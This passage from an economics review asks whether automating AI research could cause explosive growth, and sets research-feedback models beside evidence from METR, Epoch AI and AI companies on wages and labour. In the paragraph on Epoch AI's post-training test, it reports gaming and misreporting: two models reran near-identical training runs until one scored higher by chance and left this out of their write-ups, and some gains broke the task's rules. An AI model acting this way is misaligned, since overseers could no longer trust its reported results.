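Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow acceleration to weak links, which Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation leaves out. The simulation also starts with AI doing all software research, while Jones and Tonetti let automation advance from its historical pace. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. It puts the growth rate in their fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 and predicts at least 30% instead.

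### More AI researchers and more capable ones

The equation E = C × A implies that many weak researchers are equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and distinguishes two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Writing better code at the same cost counts as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code.

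The table shows how much research a laboratory can do, as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone. It applies Tadepalli's formula with his value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks.

| AI labour, relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research by about a third, because people cannot keep up with the other half. When AI labour is only ten times the human staff, enabling AI to do more of the tasks also soon stops helping, because AI and people together supply only eleven times the labour of the human staff. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

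A lasting acceleration with constant computing power and staff requires both kinds of progress. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by e percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by m percent. With σ as the elasticity between tasks, the conditions are

e × l/b > 1 and m × l/b > 1 − σ

The second condition is easier to meet if tasks are closer substitutes. It can hold even if AI never does every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

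Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return, e × l/b, at 1.07. This is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by that of research inputs, which he measures by staff numbers. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the estimate would fall below 1 if inputs had grown slightly faster.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and that software accounts for 46% of the progress. The capability return is (m × l/b) / (1 − σ), which comes to 3.45. The threshold is again 1.

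Growth accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the inputs at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence. In another 37%, only efficiency falls short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a firmer result. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for training or experiments could still stop the acceleration.

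### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a better model has to speed up research before the process can sustain itself. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. Growth accelerates if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

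Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They put the return to research at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5. For growth to accelerate, one more point on the index must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

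Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported working about four times as fast with AI, equivalent to 9% compounded 16 times. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

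This conclusion depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for different fields of AI. At 1.9, the required gain is about 8% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough. They also calculate that, with returns in this range and no other bottleneck, fully automated research would make AI progress ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

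An acceleration may also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 82% more efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the gain to 98%, and no further improvement can bring it to 100%. Cunningham and colleagues call this short acceleration a growth spurt, and expect such spurts because AI is better at some parts of research than at others.

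They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. AI could rapidly get better at improving its own training code without becoming much more useful to a hospital. In that case, A would accelerate in the research equation, but GDP would not.

### How many researchers can work at once

All the estimates so far assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage however many researchers there already are. Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the review with Korinek, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test changes in sequence.

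AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from one another's results. Trammell calls what lets them do this parallelization technology. The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits the amount of effective research.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

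- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The research equation gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work together grows in proportion to A^q, where q is below 1. The growth rate of A then varies as A^(q × l − b). With l = 0.75 and b = 0.5, as on the first path above, the singularity comes after 8 years without this limit and after 20 years if q is 0.8. If q is two thirds, A grows at a steady 50% a year.

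A return to research above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion driven by the number of AI researchers. Nobody has yet measured the equivalent of q. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He also notes that AI can speed up research in other ways, for example if each agent becomes more intelligent or a group of agents thinks more diversely than people do.

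### A different kind of threshold

The onset and completion thresholds, A* and A**, are levels of productivity that depend on what AI and people cost with today's technology. The condition l/b > 1 is about how fast A changes as it rises, and reaching a particular level of A does not satisfy it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the same point about model capability.

Whether an economy has passed one threshold therefore does not determine whether it has passed the other. In the standard example, two economies with A at 3 have the same wages, prices and output, even if l/b is 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other. Firms may also replace all substitutable labour in final production while AI progress is slowing down.

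Davidson and colleagues' 13% is a level of automation that an economy could cross, but it also differs from A*. Firms that adopt AI to save on wages do not consider whether doing so brings the economy's feedback loops closer to an explosion.

### What happens to wages and prices

The conditions for explosive growth do not determine wages, but the resulting path of A can be put into the standard example. Suppose A is at the onset threshold of 2 and growing at 50% a year, with the same two returns to research as before. Suppose also that AI companies use their own AI. Research uses only its own computing power and takes no workers from the other sectors. The price of AI always equals the substitutable wage, wS.

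| Year | GDP if l/b = 1.5 | wS | GDP if l/b = 0.5 | wS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.088 | 1.27 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 0.010 | 1.91 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 25.4 | 0.0003 | 2.82 | 0.021 |

The two economies reach A** after about 12 and 14 months, so they are hard to tell apart early in the transition. The substitutable wage falls towards zero in both, so explosive growth does not cause the fall, though it makes it happen sooner. Explosive growth matters for the other two groups because their wages rise with output.

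Weak links can make the effect on wages positive. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and people do the other half, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and each group of tasks initially receives half of income. If machines become four times as productive at their own tasks, output rises by 60% and labour's share rises from 50% to 80%, because people now do the scarce work. Wages rise to about 2.6 times their original level. Further automation lowers labour's share by taking tasks away from people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share depends on which effect is stronger. Wages could therefore rise for decades before machines take over the last tasks.

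### Whether the path is unique

In the research equation, the current level of A determines how fast A rises. From any positive starting level, A can follow only one path, and in the standard example this gives one path for wages, prices and output. Many adoption intensities remain possible at each point on that path.

Growth can be almost impossible to predict even when its path is unique. It accelerates when l/b is 1.02, as in the example with l at 0.51, and slows down when l/b is 0.98. The estimates by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues are far too imprecise to distinguish these two cases.

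Growth may follow more than one path if research effort depends on expectations. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund much of their spending with outside investment instead of revenue. Suppose that A would grow by 42% a year with current funding, and that investors will fund twice the research effort only if they expect growth of at least 60%. With l at 0.75, doubling the effort raises growth to about 71%. If investors expect 71%, they provide the money and growth is 71%, but if they expect 42%, they do not and growth stays at 42%. Either expectation proves correct, as can happen in Wang and Wong's economy, even though A and the research technology are the same in both cases.

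In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, organisations that share their improvements can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. If each organisation shares only when it expects the others to, the same technology could lead either to accelerating progress or to progress that gradually slows.

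## Evidence on how far AI replaces labour in making AI

In Jackson and Kanik's model, every hour of work at an AI company is either substitutable or complementary labour. Companies do not publish their staffing in these terms, so measurement has to start from tasks. A list of tasks suits the model better than a list of jobs, because one job can include both kinds of labour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Its researchers used their own judgement to rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

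### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

AI does best where a computer can check the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on work relevant to AI research. The longest checkable tasks that a model completes half the time now take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

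ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of 27 hours might be 12 or 62. How fast AI is becoming able to replace labour is therefore better established than how much labour it can already replace.

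METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues had called for an experiment like this to measure how much a more capable model adds to research. By their threshold, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch's capabilities index increases research by about 15%. A 1.8-fold gain would exceed that threshold if Fable 5 scored less than about four points above Opus 4.6. However, the pilot covered a single task of the kind AI does best and counted only human hours, so research as a whole would gain less.

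Even within engineering, AI can replace labour in some tasks more than in others. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Tests by Anthropic and OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite show a similar pattern, with models generally beating people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but seldom solving complex debugging problems. Treating all coding as substitutable would therefore overstate how much labour AI can replace.

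### Research that needs judgement

METR also tested models on tasks where success is harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of AI on a whole research project. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked each to develop a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. It compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method.

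On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared runs of equal length and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, and even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not fully solve the task even though their training data probably included the published method, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

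Both of the original models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Someone therefore has to check every result. In the economic model, AI that does a substitutable task badly or dishonestly creates extra complementary work, so its true price includes the cost of the checker's time.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues report two case studies in which they gave agents research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they closely match the model's division of labour, since the agents could do the substitutable engineering but failed at the research itself.

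However, some evidence suggests that the complementary group is shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly relative to people's. Choosing a next step or proposing an idea is only part of judgement, though.

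In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. If that system could also do most of the judging, AI could substitute for many of the workers who now complement it, and in the model their pay would also depend on the price of AI.

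Replacement is also incomplete outside AI companies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. Epoch AI does not sell AI, so this evidence is more about substitution in final production than in the AI sector.

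### How much faster AI companies work

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The implied gain in research output is smaller because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the parts of the job combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, research output rises 2.8-fold (8^0.5). If coding took a quarter, it rises 1.7-fold. Both estimates assume that each line of new code is as useful as a line of the old. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4-fold to twofold.

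METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results rather than activity. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

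*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

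This is evidence of research feedback, because it concerns how fast AI productivity, A, is rising. It is much weaker evidence of how many workers AI has replaced, because AI can double the pace of research by making the remaining researchers more productive. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

### Staff, chips and experiments

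The exponents s and c in Jackson and Kanik's model are shares of cost, so one could in principle calculate them from an AI company's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company minimises its costs and its research has constant returns to scale, each input's share of research costs equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input rises by 1%. If researchers' salaries are a third of those costs, 1% more researchers produce about 0.33% more research.

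Researchers' salaries also made up roughly a third of the cost of training models in a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The share depends heavily on which computing costs are included. By another estimate they cite, final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. If a company spends 50 on researchers, 10 on the final run and 90 on experiments, salaries are 83% of the cost when only the final run is included, but 33% when the experiments are included too. Jackson and Kanik's AI sector also has to run its models for customers, which takes more computing power and would probably lower labour's share further.

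When AI companies use their own AI, their accounts don't clearly show how much labour it replaces, because AI that replaces an engineer appears as a computing cost. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, doubling about every 27 days. The share must have started below 1% to grow that much, so it could still be modest.

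A falling salary share could therefore mean that AI is doing the work of staff or that experiments need more chips. A second OpenAI report from November, *Research acceleration* (2026), compares agents' usage with the cost of human labour, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI for research.

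Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. This growth is compatible with extensive substitution of AI for labour, because a rapidly growing company can hire even while AI does a larger share of its work. In the model, before the completion threshold, AI companies can also employ many substitutable workers or none at the same wages.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

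If AI makes research labour abundant, progress could still depend on the supply of chips for experiments. How much it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from changes in the two inputs' relative prices in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Compute and labour look like substitutes if all experimental compute counts equally, but like complements if progress depends on the number of experiments at the scale of the newest models.

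The same data can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers and a company responds by using 30 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution is then log 30 / log 10, or about 1.5, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. Now suppose the newest models have also grown, so that a useful experiment takes 30 times as much compute. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments, even though an experiment now costs three times as much relative to a researcher's pay, which implies an elasticity of zero between experiments and researchers.

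The right count depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for initial training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. This favours the second count, because small tests would miss some improvements. But they also suggest another explanation for the gap. Researchers may look for methods that suit large models because they expect to have more compute. If the supply of chips were constant, researchers might look for different improvements.

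Cunningham and colleagues still regarded Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive in September 2026. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them. A company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get, but this would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

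### What a large compute share does to the model

Adding compute to Jackson and Kanik's economy changes who gains from AI. Let k be compute's share of the cost of AI, so that s + c + k = 1, and suppose AI companies use their own AI. As A rises, substitutable workers' share of GDP still approaches zero, and the AI sector's Domar weight approaches aS/(1 − s). Complementary workers receive a fraction c of the sector's sales, and chip owners receive a fraction k.

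The table compares the standard example with an economy where salaries, split equally between the two kinds of labour, are a third of the cost of AI. It assumes that compute has no other use and combines with labour as in a Cobb-Douglas function.

| Long-run share of GDP | Before AI | Only labour makes AI (s = c = 1/2) | Compute is two thirds of the cost (s = c = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable workers | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
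| Complementary workers | 33.3% | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| Final-goods-specific workers | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Owners of compute | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |

When only labour makes AI, the wage of workers who complement AI can eventually double relative to GDP. With the larger compute share, it can rise by only 20%. These workers would still gain faster than the economy as a whole, but the difference would be much harder to detect. If compute is a poor substitute for labour and also the scarcer of the two, compute owners would receive even more of the gain.

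The fall in the substitutable wage is less sensitive. As long as AI and labour cost the same, a 1% rise in A lowers this wage relative to the combined cost of the other inputs into AI by 1/(1 − s) percent, which is 2% in the standard example and 1.2% in the economy with more compute.

### What pay and employment could show

None of the tests of AI's abilities measures wages. Cunningham and colleagues report that nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity here means output per worker, they expected to need about 0.6% fewer workers.

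These small numbers are not strong evidence against the wage predictions. In the standard example, GDP is 0.8% higher than before AI when A is about 2.34. By then the substitutable wage has fallen by 15% and the complementary wage has risen by 16%, but everyone still has a job. The example exaggerates the likely size of the effect because it puts a third of GDP in substitutable work, but it shows why wages are a more sensitive test than output or employment.

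The prediction for complementary workers would gain support if the pay of people whose work AI cannot do rose relative to GDP per worker as AI spread, both in AI companies and at other employers such as banks and hospitals. In the model, the rise occurs at both because other employers have to match what AI companies offer. A rise at only a few AI companies would instead suggest that they were competing for particular people or sharing profits with their workers.

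High salaries for AI researchers are, by themselves, weak evidence of how far AI replaces labour. Researchers take years to train, so any sudden growth in demand raises their pay for a time, even if AI replaces nobody. Because AI companies depend heavily on outside investment, salaries may also reflect what investors expect AI to earn later. The value of pay in shares and options also moves with the stock market. If AI takes over junior work, average pay rises because the remaining staff are more senior.

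The model predicts that the pay of workers whom AI can replace will fall along with the price of AI for the same work, including at firms that use no AI. Steady pay in an occupation where AI had long been able to do the same work reliably for much less would be evidence against the model. But contracts and minimum wages can delay a fall in pay, so hiring may drop first.

This test has to use the price of finished work, not the price of AI-generated text, which has fallen faster than any occupation's pay. Finishing a task also requires checking, and some attempts fail. Suppose that an agent's attempt at a three-hour task costs $20 to run and $50 of a person's time to check, and that 46% of attempts succeed, as in OpenAI's tests. If failed attempts are repeated with the same chance of success, a finished task costs $152 on average. Free computing would lower this only to $109, whereas raising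 the success rate to 92% would halve it to $76. The price of finished work can therefore fall slowly even when the price of text falls quickly, and it could fall suddenly if a model became more reliable.

The choice of comparison group can hide or exaggerate AI's effect on the pay of substitutable workers. In the model, competition for jobs gives these workers the same wage everywhere, so a study that compares firms with and without AI would find no difference in their pay even if AI had cut it by half. Comparing them with complementary workers would exaggerate the effect. At A = 2.34, complementary workers earn 36% more than substitutable workers, but less than half of that gap comes from the fall in substitutable workers' pay. Final-goods-specific workers, such as nurses and teachers, are a better comparison group in theory because their wage tracks GDP, but governments set the pay of many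 of them, and public budgets can hold it down for years.

Changes in who has a job can also make average pay rise even as AI replaces workers. Suppose an occupation has 80 senior workers who earn 100 each and 20 junior workers who earn 50 each, for an average of 90. If AI replaces all the junior workers, average pay rises by 11% although nobody has had a raise. Following the same people over time, including those who leave the occupation, would avoid this error, but it would still miss young people who never got a first job there. A study of pay therefore also needs data on hiring.
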